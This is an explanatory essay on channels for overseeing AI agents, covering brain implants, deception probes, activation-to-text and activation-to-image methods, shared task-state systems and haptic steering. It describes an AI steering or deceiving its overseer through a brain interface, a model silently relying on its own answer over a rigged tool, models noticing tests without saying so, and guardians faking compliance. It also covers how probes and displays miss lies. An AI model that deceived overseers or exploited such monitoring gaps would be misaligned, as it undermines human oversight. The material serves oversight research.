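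The groups chose correctly in 81.25% of trials on average, or 13 out of 16, compared with 8 expected from guessing. Each pulse carried at most one bit, and safety rules required eight seconds between pulses. This limits the link into the brain to 0.125 bits a second, 1/80 of an expert typist's speed.

The experiment also tested whether receivers could tell good advice from bad. In each group the software chose one sender at random and made that sender's signal wrong in 10 of the 16 trials. Jiang and colleagues then measured how much each sender's decisions (S) revealed about the receiver's (R), using mutual information:

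MI(R,S) = Σ p(r,s) × log₂ [ p(r,s) / ( p(r) × p(s) ) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of the two decisions. If the receiver ignores the sender, p(r,s) equals p(r) × p(s), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. If the receiver always follows the sender and both answers are equally common, the total is 1 bit. The total averaged 0.336 bits for the reliable senders and 0.051 for the unreliable ones. Small samples inflate these figures, and the researchers estimate the excess here at about 0.045 bits. They call this negligible, which is fair for the reliable senders, but it accounts for most of the unreliable senders' 0.051 bits. Over the session, the receivers' choices followed the reliable sender more and more closely, but there was no such trend for the unreliable one.

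The receivers had two aids that an overseer of an AI agent might lack. The screen showed whose advice each pulse carried, and after every trial they saw whether the line had cleared. The phosphene looked the same whether the advice was right or wrong. An operator whose agent works for hours may learn the outcome late or never. The unreliable sender was also wrong most of the time from the beginning, so a few trials were enough to expose the problem. It would be harder to catch a system that gave good advice for months and then misled its operator once. Jiang and colleagues list malicious senders among the cases still to be tested.

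### Artificial sight and touch in 2025 and 2026

Visual prostheses carry far more than one bit at a time. PRIMA, made by Science Corporation, is for people whose macular degeneration has destroyed the light receptors at the centre of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the processed picture in near-infrared light to a 2-by-2-millimetre chip under the retina. The chip's 378 pixels turn the light into electric pulses at 30 frames a second, and the surviving retinal cells pass the signal to the brain.

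*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 people who received the implant, 32 of whom returned for testing after a year. Of those, 26 (81%) could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. Without zoom, their average acuity was 20/417, meaning they had to stand 20 feet from a letter that a person with normal sight could read from 417 feet. This is almost exactly the limit set by the pixel size. The glasses could magnify up to 12 times, which let users read smaller print. At home, 27 of the 32 read letters, numbers or words.

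The trial had no control group, and the manufacturer analysed the data. But acuity without the glasses did not change, so the device probably produced the gain. Its value in daily life is less clear, because a questionnaire on the effects of poor sight showed no improvement. Holz and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little. Nineteen people had a total of 26 serious adverse events, all linked to the surgery and most of them soon resolved. Someone who is going blind may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy operator would need a very good reason to.

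Implants in the visual cortex bypass the eye, and so far they convey less. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a woman, blind for 16 years, who saw phosphenes from 88 of her 96 electrodes and after training recognised letters such as I, L, C, V and O. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that blind people with the 60-electrode Orion implant could locate targets the size of a fist. The same review cites a 1,024-channel experiment in which monkeys identified the direction of artificial motion 70 to 80% of the time. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* describes the largest human implants in these sources, with 400 electrodes in one blind man and 512 in another. *The unexpected sight*, by Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, stated in February 2026 that no cortical visual prosthesis was yet available for clinical use.

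Neuralink's Blindsight implant would send a camera's picture to electrodes in the visual cortex. Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first implant was coming "soon", according to *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026), but nobody has received one. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* notes that Neuralink has published results only from monkeys, and that in 2025 one of its engineers described an animal that responded to artificial flashes two times out of three. Musk has also suggested that later versions could show infrared or radar, as IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* reports. Those versions would be closer to what an operator needs because they would convey sensor readings that the eyes cannot pick up, though a thermal camera with a screen already does this for infrared.

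Artificial touch is further along in one respect, because patients have used it while controlling a machine. Sensors in a robotic hand set the strength of stimulation in the touch cortex, and Hu and colleagues report that this feedback improved one patient's control. More elaborate patterns have conveyed edges, curves and movement across the skin, but the sensations often feel artificial. In *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*, three people compared the stimulation with real pressure on a part of the hand that could still feel. Pulses that imitated natural nerve activity felt more like real pressure than simple pulses did, but only on 32% of the electrodes. For a warning signal, a more important limitation is that the sensation can fade in less than a minute under continuous stimulation, so an operator might stop feeling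 an alarm while the danger continued.

Merge Labs hopes to avoid implanted electrodes by using ultrasound. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that two Merge Labs team members came from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that had used ultrasound to detect hearing-related brain activity in patients with head injuries. This technique reads brain activity by tracking blood flow, which rises where nerve cells are active. Zhang's *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (2026) puts the technique's spatial resolution at about a tenth of a millimetre, but it cannot follow changes faster than one or two seconds because blood flow responds slowly. Systems that use ultrasound to both read and stimulate are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Merge Labs has not said what applications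 it will offer, and the "much higher bandwidth" that OpenAI expects from it is still an aim.

### How much a write channel could carry

Consider a small black-and-white camera frame of 640 by 480 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, or 8 bits:

640 × 480 × 8 = 2,457,600 bits

A coding agent's status can be much smaller, at just 10 bits. Two bits show whether it is working, waiting, stuck or finished. Four identify which of 16 tools it is using, three rate the risk of its current action on an eight-level scale, and one shows whether the action is reversible.

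The table compares channels on these two tasks. The first two rows are hardware maximums, with every pixel or electrode either on or off. The maximum for the 512-electrode implant is based on six patterns a second, because pulse trains in the human visual cortex have typically lasted about a sixth of a second. The next two rows are closer to what a person might take in. They are based on one letter a second from the set of five above, and one touch a second at any of eight strengths, which is a guess at what a trained user could distinguish.

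| Channel | Bits per second | Time for one camera frame | Time for one 10-bit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMA, hardware maximum | 11,340 | 3.6 minutes | 0.03 seconds (one frame) |
| 512-electrode cortical implant, hardware maximum | 3,072 | 13 minutes | 0.17 seconds (one pattern) |
| One touch electrode, eight strengths | 3 | 9 days | 3.3 seconds |
| Cortical implant, one of five letters | 2.3 | 12 days | 4.3 seconds |
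| BrainNet, one pulse every eight seconds | 0.125 | 228 days | 80 seconds |

Even at its maximum, PRIMA would carry less than half a percent of the camera frame each second. Its users get less, because the frames come fast enough to blend into one steady picture. Several of these channels could deliver the 10-bit status within seconds to someone who had learned the code, but ten small lights on a desk would show it at once and without surgery. A write interface would be worthwhile only where the operator's eyes, ears and skin were all too busy to take in 10 more bits.

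An image made of a few hundred points also leaves out most of the scene. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) tests one way to choose what to show, in a simulation with 600 phosphenes. Software fills in the shape of the object the user is looking at, instead of drawing every edge in view. People recognised objects better this way. The user chooses the object, but the software still determines where it ends. If the software merged a child and the post beside them into a single shape, the user would have no reason to look again.

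### Steering the overseer

niplav warned about manipulation through write access, which could take two forms. An AI could send a false message in a code the operator understands, such as the pattern for "low risk" while it deletes a database, just as it could with a misleading screen. Write access might also allow a new form, in which the AI changes how the operator perceives the evidence without sending any message.

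*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist et al., 2025) provides early evidence that software can plan this kind of influence. The researchers worked with two macaques that had electrodes in a part of the visual cortex that responds to whole objects. They recorded the cells' responses to 4,000 images and matched each electrode to a location in an artificial neural network. They then simulated stimulation in the network to predict which electrodes and images would produce the largest shift in the animal's choices. They tested these predictions while each monkey judged which of two pictures matched the one it had just seen.

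The predicted and actual shifts correlated at r = 0.53, so the predictions accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation. In a second experiment, the stimulation moved one monkey's choices significantly in the intended direction. The signal from the other monkey's implant had deteriorated too far for the test. The research is meant to improve artificial sight, and its effects are far from mind control. The researchers needed days of preparation and images tailored to each electrode, and they changed a choice between two pictures, not a belief or a goal. But an overseer's decision sometimes depends on this kind of choice, such as whether a blurred shape on the road is a person.

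Stimulation can also have unplanned effects. The patient described by Alfaro and colleagues had been completely blind for more than three years when he joined a trial of a cortical implant. Two days after surgery, during the first stimulation tests, he began to see light and movement with his own eyes. His acuity improved over the following months, and 18 months after surgeons removed the electrodes it was still 11 times better than before the implant. Although this is a single case with a good outcome, it suggests that an overseer would not know what months of stimulation might do to their perception, even if each pulse had been approved as safe. Only about a hundred people have received an implanted BCI in trials, according to Infobae, so rare or slow effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

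Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that the user of such a system cannot check how it interprets their brain signals, and that it could act on those signals within milliseconds, before the user is aware of any influence. They imagine systems that nudge people's moods or choices to benefit a third party. These scenarios are projections, and the paper cites no case of an AI doing this through a brain interface.

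AI systems already change people's minds through ordinary language. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. No write interface has come close to that. For now, an agent's well-written explanation of what it has done is a much greater danger to an operator than anything an implant could add.

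The comparison may not hold for better devices. An operator can reread an explanation, show it to a colleague, compare it with the files or end the conversation. The operator could do none of this with a bias introduced into perception, because they would experience it as the way things look. The objection is therefore strong against the kind of interface Musk and Bashkansky want, though weak against an implant that can spell out a few letters.

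### Possible defences

A read-only link is the simplest protection. The device would contain nothing that could stimulate the brain, and information from the machine would arrive through a screen or a speaker. The operator would be unable to feel the machine's state, but nobody has yet shown that doing so is worth much. A reading device and a speaker can still form a loop, however, as in the consumer sleep headbands Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to, which monitor EEG and respond with sound. An AI that could detect an operator's doubt might reword its report until the doubt went away. The link would be safer if it gave the AI only a narrow signal, such as a request to stop, rather than the full recording.

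If the device stimulates the brain, engineers could restrict it to a fixed code. They would publish a table giving one meaning for each pattern, build the stimulator so that it could produce only those patterns, and log every pulse. Auditors could then compare the log with what the machine was doing. BrainNet worked much like this, since the researchers set the two intensities in advance and the senders could not change them. A fixed code would prevent an AI from inventing patterns that bias perception, but it would not stop the AI from sending a listed pattern at the wrong time. The status sent to the operator should therefore be computed from records that the AI cannot edit.

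Hu and colleagues explain that a fixed code is hard to maintain because the same pulses can have different effects at different electrodes or as the tissue changes. They favour adjusting the stimulation individually, possibly with software that responds continuously to the user's brain. This may well give a clearer signal, but an AI would also need such software, which keeps varying the stimulation and measuring the response, to learn how to steer someone. It would be safer for technicians who do not answer to the AI's developer to recalibrate the device at set intervals, even if the signal loses some quality in between.

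The remaining defence puts the channel under separate control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a guardian model, a second AI that checks each action or data transfer the first one proposes and blocks any that breach the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer owes a client. Experts would train it by rating its decisions in simulated cases. They acknowledge that a guardian might learn to look compliant during evaluation and behave differently in use, and that a compromised chip from an outside supplier could tamper with the system underneath it. They therefore add independent review boards and monitoring for gradual drift.

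Who runs the guardian matters as much as how it works. If one company builds the AI, trains the guardian and owns the stimulator, the operator still relies on that company alone. An outside body that could cut the channel without the company's cooperation would better protect the operator's independence. Pulses arrive hundreds of times a second, too fast for its staff to approve each one, but they could set the limits in advance, inspect the logs afterwards, and periodically switch the stimulation off and ask the operator to judge the same evidence again.

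## Showing an AI model's internal state to the eye

One proposal from AI safety forums is to turn a model's internal state into something an operator can watch, since vision is already a fast channel into the brain and needs no implant. The proposal separates slow oversight, in which people spend days or weeks on logs, experiments and deployment decisions, from fast oversight, in which someone has seconds or minutes to notice that the system is becoming dangerous and stop it. Reading is too slow for fast oversight because an agent can write far more in an hour than a person can read. By sight, people can take in a whole scene at once and are good at picking out the odd item.

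The simplest technique is a log of symbols. The developer prompts or trains the model to mark each step with an emoji, such as a magnifying glass for searching or a warning sign for uncertainty. An operator can scan a column of emoji much faster than the text beside it. But the model picks the emoji, so a model that hides a mistake in its text can also hide it in its emoji.

The proposal's more ambitious displays use activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes each word. Software could colour each word by one or two scores computed from them. If hue showed deception and saturation showed how much is at stake, a vivid red word would mean a probable lie about something important. An image generator could turn activations into pictures, so that a dog appears when the model is processing the idea of a dog, and a continuous series of pictures would make a video. For hundreds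 of agents on one project, the proposal suggests a single combined video, or a swarm of moving particles coloured by state, with a network showing which agents are interacting. An operator could see from the swarm where to look, but not what had gone wrong.

### From activations to a coloured word

Coloured words are the easiest of these displays to build. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through 32 layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of activations that reflect the token and the text before it.

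A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property in a model's activations. To train a probe for deception, Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true statements and cut off the last five words of each. They presented each fragment as the model's own reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The fragment was identical both times, so any difference in its activations had to come from the instruction. They chose layer 12, where the honest and deceptive activations separated almost perfectly.

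The simplest probe subtracts the average activations of the honest examples (μ⁻) from those of the deceptive ones (μ⁺):

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, θ, is a direction from honest to deceptive. To score a new token, the software multiplies each of the token's activations by the matching number in θ and adds up the products. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, instead finds a direction by looking for the boundary that best separates the two groups. The display uses the logistic regression direction and colors tokens red if they score as deceptive and blue if they score as honest.

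Suppose, for illustration, that each token had only two activations, a and b, averaging (3, 1) in the deceptive examples and (1, 2) in the honest ones. Then θ is (2, −1). Subtracting 2.5 puts zero halfway between the two averages:

score = 2a − b − 2.5

The software colours a word red if its score is above +1, blue if it is below −1, and grey otherwise. An agent that has opened only half the files in a folder writes "I checked every file". Later it correctly warns the user about a phishing message by writing "That email is fake".

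| Word | Activations (a, b) | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (2, 1) | +0.5 | grey |
| checked | (3, 1) | +2.5 | red |
| every | (3.5, 0.5) | +4.0 | red |
| file | (2, 1.5) | 0 | grey |
| That | (1, 2) | −2.5 | blue |
| email | (1.5, 1.5) | −1.0 | grey |
| is | (1.5, 2) | −1.5 | blue |
| fake | (3, 0.5) | +3.0 | red |

The red on "fake" is a false alarm, because the agent is truthfully reporting someone else's lie. Averaging the scores in each sentence gives +1.75 for the false report and −0.5 for the honest warning, so an alarm set at +1 would flag only the first. An operator watching single words would see red in both sentences and have to read the warning to dismiss the false alarm.

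### How often the colour is right

Bajwa and Poesio measure a deception probe's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Three of their five probes scored 1.000 on new examples of the kind used in training. The best probe scored 0.992 on another test where, as in training, the replies were identical and only the background instructions made them honest or deceptive. The best probe scored 0.706 on 371 role-play scenarios where the lie was in the reply itself, as when a student invents a family emergency to get an extension.

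An overseer also needs to know how many alarms are false. With the alarm set to go off for 1% of honest replies, the best probe caught 7.8% of the role-play lies. At those rates, if an agent gave 10,000 replies and 100 of them were lies, the probe would catch about 8 lies and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

Larger models seem easier to read. Bajwa and Poesio note that a similar probe from Apollo Research scored 0.964 on the same role-play set with a 70-billion-parameter model, nearly nine times the size of theirs. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of such probes rose from chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters to 70–80% in those above 7 billion, and passed 90% in versions trained to reason. Today's leading models are much larger, so the 7.8% figure may be too pessimistic for them.

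Operators who see red on the display will want to respond, and Bajwa and Poesio's interface lets them steer the model by adding a probe's direction to its activations as it runs. In one test, they steered everyday conversations towards "high stakes". The model's own judgement of whether a conversation was high-stakes shifted by more than the normal gap between low- and high-stakes conversations. But when the model wrote replies under the same steering, an AI judge rated their urgency at only 2.38 out of 10, compared with 1.67 without steering, and found them less coherent. A control that changes the display in this way could make operators think they had changed the model's behaviour.

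### Turning activations into words

A colour answers only a question that somebody chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained language models to describe activations in English. One model, the verbaliser, receives a single token's activations in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and has to recover the original numbers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the reason for the second model. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers cannot check a description directly, and they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They measure this by the fraction of variance explained:

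FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The trained systems reached reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the score for always guessing the mean and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into components that a person or another model must then label.

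The descriptions revealed things that the model's text left out. In one test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked it to do a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had given a different one. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text.

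The descriptions also contain invented details, such as the name of a historical source that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can learn to allow for this, but each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token would give an operator 500 times as much to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The method therefore suits oversight in which someone has time to study a suspicious passage.

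An activation oracle gives shorter answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training a language model to take in another model's activations along with a question about them, so an operator could ask whether an agent believes it is being tested. The risk is that the oracle answers confidently with little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes the developers' warning that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles' blind spots for particular concepts and warns that a concept can be present in the activations even if the oracle cannot express it.

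### Turning activations into pictures

*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) turns activations into pictures, using models that handle both text and images. Its method, the V-LENS, takes one token's activations, rescales them for the layer that will receive them, and puts them in place of the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model's own image generator then draws the result. When asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, four models answered "Africa" without writing "elephant", but the activations at the word "animal" produced a picture of an elephant.

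The V-LENS's success depended heavily on the test. In a small set of questions that described an object without naming it, all of which the models had answered correctly, the V-LENS showed the object at the last word of its description at least two thirds of the time in each of five models. Methods that translate the same activations into words did much worse, placing the object among their ten most likely words for at most four questions per model. On a fresh set of questions, the V-LENS showed the object only 33% of the time, averaged over three models. A stricter test required it to show different objects for the same word in two contexts, such as an elephant and a tree for "trunk". It did so for between 2 and 8 of 30 pairs in each of the four models tested.

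An operator can conclude little when a concept is missing from the picture, because, as Braun and colleagues stress, the activations may still contain it. In one model, pictures of the activations just before it answered showed the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. A display that used only layer 27 would have missed the object every time. The tests also used things that are easy to draw, such as animals, bread and bicycles. It is much less clear what picture would show an operator that an agent had deleted the wrong file.

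### A work state that people and agents share

For an agent that works with files and applications, showing the state of the work may be more useful. *CrabOS* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes an operating system built on this idea. Most agent systems keep an agent's goals, progress and memory in private storage, which people can reach only through the functions its developers provided. CrabOS stores them as structured text that people and agents can both read and edit. It also lets an agent see what a person is currently doing, such as which page of a document they have open. Every action by a person, an app or an agent passes through the same gateway, which identifies who is acting, checks their permissions, waits for the user's approval where the rules require it, and then carries out the action. Saving these requests gives a record of what each party did.

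This design could give an operator relevant information and a way to intervene, since editing a task file changes what the agent does next. But the operator still has to read the files. Yang and Ma supported the design with case studies of what the system can do, but did not test whether it helps people oversee agents better.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that gives a more selective view. It lists what the user wants changed, what must stay the same, and what the applications now show. If a user postpones a meeting, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. A separate AI verifier checks fresh screenshots against the list, so the agent can't declare its own work finished. In an automated benchmark, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, while an agent working directly did so in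 18. TaskVM took 2.2 times as long. The verifier and the agent run on the same model, so they may misread a screen in the same way.

### Tests with people

Yang, Pu and colleagues also had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs, using both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. On seven-point scales, TaskVM raised their trust from 4.36 to 5.54 and their sense of control from 4.63 to 5.56. By the end of a task, 18 of the 35 interventions scored in each condition were correct. The researchers treat this equal result as a check that neither set-up offered easier chances to intervene, not as a finding about the interfaces. People correctly answered 85% of questions about the state of the task with TaskVM and 73% with the chat window, but only eight participants had answered such questions under both conditions, too few to establish a difference. Trust clearly rose without evidence that people intervened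 any better. If the same happened in real use, a clearer display could make automation bias worse.

No known experiment measures whether displaying activations helps people catch an agent's errors. The closest experiments involve chatbots. Bajwa and Poesio describe a dashboard, built in 2024 by Chen, Wu, DePodesta and others, that showed a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class and let the user change them. It helped participants expose biased behaviour and gave them a stronger sense of control. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny (2025) showed online participants a chart that used activations to predict the personality of a chatbot they were designing. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, so they could have learned from the chart, but seeing it did not change their designs.

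### What a red word measures

The main technical objection is that a display shows what the probe measures, which may not be what the model perceives or intends. A word turns red because the model's activations for it resemble those in the probe's training examples. Bajwa and Poesio's deceptive examples all followed an instruction to deceive, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction more than the lying. That would explain why it did so well when background instructions defined the lie and so badly on role-play. They admit a similar doubt about their sycophancy probe, which may partly detect replies that repeat the user's words, whether or not the user was right.

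A model may also have no single signal that accompanies every deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares detecting deception with interrogation, which works to the extent that liars tend to be stressed, although a person can lie calmly. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions linked to deception, depending on the model, so a display based on one direction might miss lies that show up along another.

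Pictures are even easier to over-interpret, because an image generator fills in gaps from its training. *Do You Remember?* (2026) reports blurred faces decoded from a language model's activations. The images seemed to show that the model had kept the face's outline and skin tone, but a controlled experiment later showed that the decoder had supplied this structure.

Developers can also train a model until its pictures look right. Braun and colleagues did this with three models to improve their display, and its success rate at showing what the word "it" referred to rose from 2–11% to 86–94%. In a separate experiment, they trained one model to produce wrong pictures, such as white bread after time in a toaster. The share of correct pictures fell from 52.5% to 27.1%, while the share of correct written answers fell only from 36.3% to 34.6%. An operator watching the pictures would have thought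 the model had become much worse at following the stories.

The displays can still be useful despite these results, because a probe does not rely on the model's account of itself and so can provide evidence when that account is false. The operator gains the most independence if people outside the company that built the model train the probe and test it on cases where deception and its usual signs do not occur together, such as honest reports about scams.

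### Why a person should watch

If a probe produces a number, a line of code can compare it with a threshold, so nobody needs to look at colours. Probes also need very little computing. Bajwa and Poesio cite one that rivalled specially trained AI monitors at recognising high-stakes conversations while using up to a million times less computing. Where the signal is text, another AI can read it, as AI agents did in the audit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to test their descriptions. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated checker far outperformed people.

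The forum proposal concedes that weaker AIs that people trust can probably do any task a person can do in minutes, and that they could then replace people in fast oversight. But it argues that people may still be worth using for high-stakes decisions rare enough that the cost of their time doesn't matter, and in fields where trusted AI is not robust enough.

Checking every alarm is worth the time if one missed lie could cause a disaster. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, a person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 107 alarms would finish in 54 minutes. But of the 100 lies, the person would see only the 8 that the probe had caught, and checking the alarms more carefully would not reveal the other 92.

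The point about robustness holds only if the person has evidence that the automated monitor lacks. An operator who judges by the colour alone will be wrong whenever the probe is, but one who uses the colour to decide where to look, and then checks the files or the camera picture, can catch some of the probe's mistakes.

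## Feeling a machine's intention through the steering wheel

The displays described so far are all visual. A driver can also feel part of a machine's state through the steering wheel, if a motor turns the wheel while the driver is holding it. Engineers call this haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch and force). Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, define it as an arrangement in which a person and an automatic system both exert forces on one control, whose position directly steers the vehicle. The driver therefore uses the same grip to steer and to feel how the automation is steering. Carmakers already sell simple versions as lane-keeping assistance, and researchers have tested the idea for more than twenty years. The main alternative is traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns.

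### How the wheel carries the machine's action

The software first works out a target angle for the wheel, for instance by aiming at a point on the lane's centre line some distance ahead. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, then set the motor's torque, or turning force, by a simple rule:

τ = K × (θ_target − θ_actual)

The wheel behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target angle, and K is the stiffness of that spring. Griffiths and Gillespie compare the feeling to driving along a rut in the road. A driver who agrees with the automation can relax and let the wheel turn, and one who disagrees can push harder. The driver can override the automation as long as the motor is weaker than the driver's arms.

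Abbink and colleagues call the stiffness the "level of haptic authority". At zero the driver steers alone, and when it is too high for anyone to resist, the car steers itself. Software can take away the driver's authority in other ways too. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches race driving with adjustable assistance. At the highest setting, the motor adds a torque meant to cancel whatever the driver applies, so drivers may feel the automation through the wheel without being able to overrule it.

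To feel what the automation is doing, the driver has to distinguish the motor's torque from other forces on the wheel, such as friction and the tyres' pull towards the centre. Griffiths and Gillespie argue that a driver who knows the car well can do this. But the motor's torque depends on both how stiffly the automation holds its target angle and how far the wheel is from that angle, and the driver knows neither. If the stiffness is 0.1 newton-metres per degree and the wheel is 6 degrees from the target, the torque is 0.6 newton-metres, or about 3 newtons at the rim of a wheel 40 centimetres across. A stiffness of 0.2 and a gap of 3 degrees produce the same torque, so the driver cannot tell from one steady push whether the automation is making a large correction weakly or a small one firmly.

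The driver can find out by moving the wheel a little and feeling how the torque changes:

| | Large correction, weakly held | Small correction, firmly held |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness (newton-metres per degree) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gap (degrees) | 6 | 3 |
| Torque (newton-metres) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Torque after the driver turns the wheel 1 degree further from the target | 0.7 | 0.8 |

This works only if the target stays still in the meantime and the driver can feel a difference of 0.1 newton-metres. Real systems can be much softer than the example. In the simulator study *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan (2018) used stiffnesses from 0.0085 to 0.0255 newton-metres per degree, because drivers in a pilot test disliked anything higher. At those values, a driver would have to turn the wheel between 4 and 12 degrees to change the torque by 0.1 newton-metres,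 which would also change the car's course.

### What drivers gain while the guidance works

Griffiths and Gillespie asked 11 people to steer a simulated car along the centre of a winding road with 30 orange cylinders as obstacles. The automation followed the centre line and had no information about the cylinders, so drivers had to overpower it to get round them. In one experiment, the screen stayed blank except for brief glimpses that drivers requested. With the automation's guidance, they kept to the line at least 30% better and needed 29% less visual information. In a second experiment, the guidance made them 18 milliseconds faster at another task they did while driving.

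A driver who needs to look less has more attention free, but also has fewer chances to see what the automation has missed. A 2005 experiment by the same two researchers also placed objects in the car's path. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers in that experiment worked harder and hit more of the objects with guidance than without it.

The results are better when the automation accounts for the obstacle. Abbink and colleagues describe a steering wheel that becomes easier to turn away from a collision course. The driver chooses which side to pass on, and the motor then helps. In a simulator, this reduced crashes and shortened response times by at least 100 milliseconds, which they take as a sign that drivers were reacting partly by reflex. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on touch signals in self-driving cars, cites another experiment in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid a collision.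 They failed 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2% without it.

In ordinary driving the gains are modest. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate in which Abbink defends shared control, de Winter attacks it and Petermeijer looks for common ground. De Winter cites a narrow-road experiment in which drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering alone and 7.4 with guidance. On a wider road the figures were 23 centimetres alone and 14 to 16 with guidance. He also points out that automation can hold a lane better than people, so lane-keeping is a poor reason to keep a person involved.

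Drivers may also use the extra safety to go faster. In an experiment by Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. The speeding stopped when the researchers made the guidance weaker at high speed.

The important claim for oversight is that a driver who feels the automation through the steering wheel will catch its errors sooner. Abbink and colleagues present this in their review as a then unproven hypothesis. Most of the studies they cover compare haptic shared control with manual driving rather than with other forms of automation, and many assume that the automation is perfect.

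### Fighting the wheel

Drivers in most of these experiments sometimes pushed one way while the motor pushed the other, and some complained of fighting the system. This often happens because the driver wants to take a different path from the one the system is designed to follow. Guidance that holds the car in its lane resists a driver who wants to change lanes, and guidance towards the centre of the lane resists one who likes to cut corners.

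A stiffer wheel follows the target more closely but makes conflicts with the driver stronger. Zwaan tried to avoid this by stiffening the wheel only as the car neared the edge of its lane. Fourteen drivers had less conflict and a lower workload than with a wheel that was always stiff, and they performed about as well. Firmness then signals danger, though drivers may still mistake a firmer wheel for a larger correction.

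Another way to reduce conflict between driver and software is to have the motor do more of the steering in advance, leaving less to correct. Huijsing (2022), in *Effects and acceptance of haptic shared control design choices for car steering*, found that the highest level of this support produced 70% less conflict than the lowest, and that drivers liked it more. But they also used 81% less steering effort than in manual driving, so conflict may have been low because the software steered as they wished or because they mostly let it steer.

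Some conflict is useful for oversight because it lets the driver feel when the machine is steering somewhere they would not. The best design for oversight would remove conflicts over driving style and keep those over safety, but software that could reliably tell them apart would already be able to detect its own dangerous mistakes.

Drivers may prefer some conflict with the automation to losing it. Petermeijer describes a test-track study in which an automated car followed a path very close to a parked car. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. Drivers preferred shared control, which kept the automation on while they steered further from the parked car, even though the wheel pushed back.

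### When the automation fails or switches off

The most striking evidence for the felt link comes from a simulator study that both sides of the debate discuss. The automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been letting the automation drive went off the road. De Winter objects that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare. That matters for estimating how many lives shared control would save, but the study is still evidence that drivers are readier to recover when their hands are already steering than when they have to start.

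However, a driver who has become used to guidance is at a disadvantage when it stops, compared with one who has been steering unaided. The resulting error is called an after-effect. Delft researchers measured it with 32 drivers at 100 km/h, switching the guidance off without warning 41 metres before a curve. The table gives each driver's greatest distance from the lane centre, averaged across drivers, in that curve and in an identical one earlier in the drive.

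| Guidance | Earlier curve, guidance on | Curve after the shutdown |
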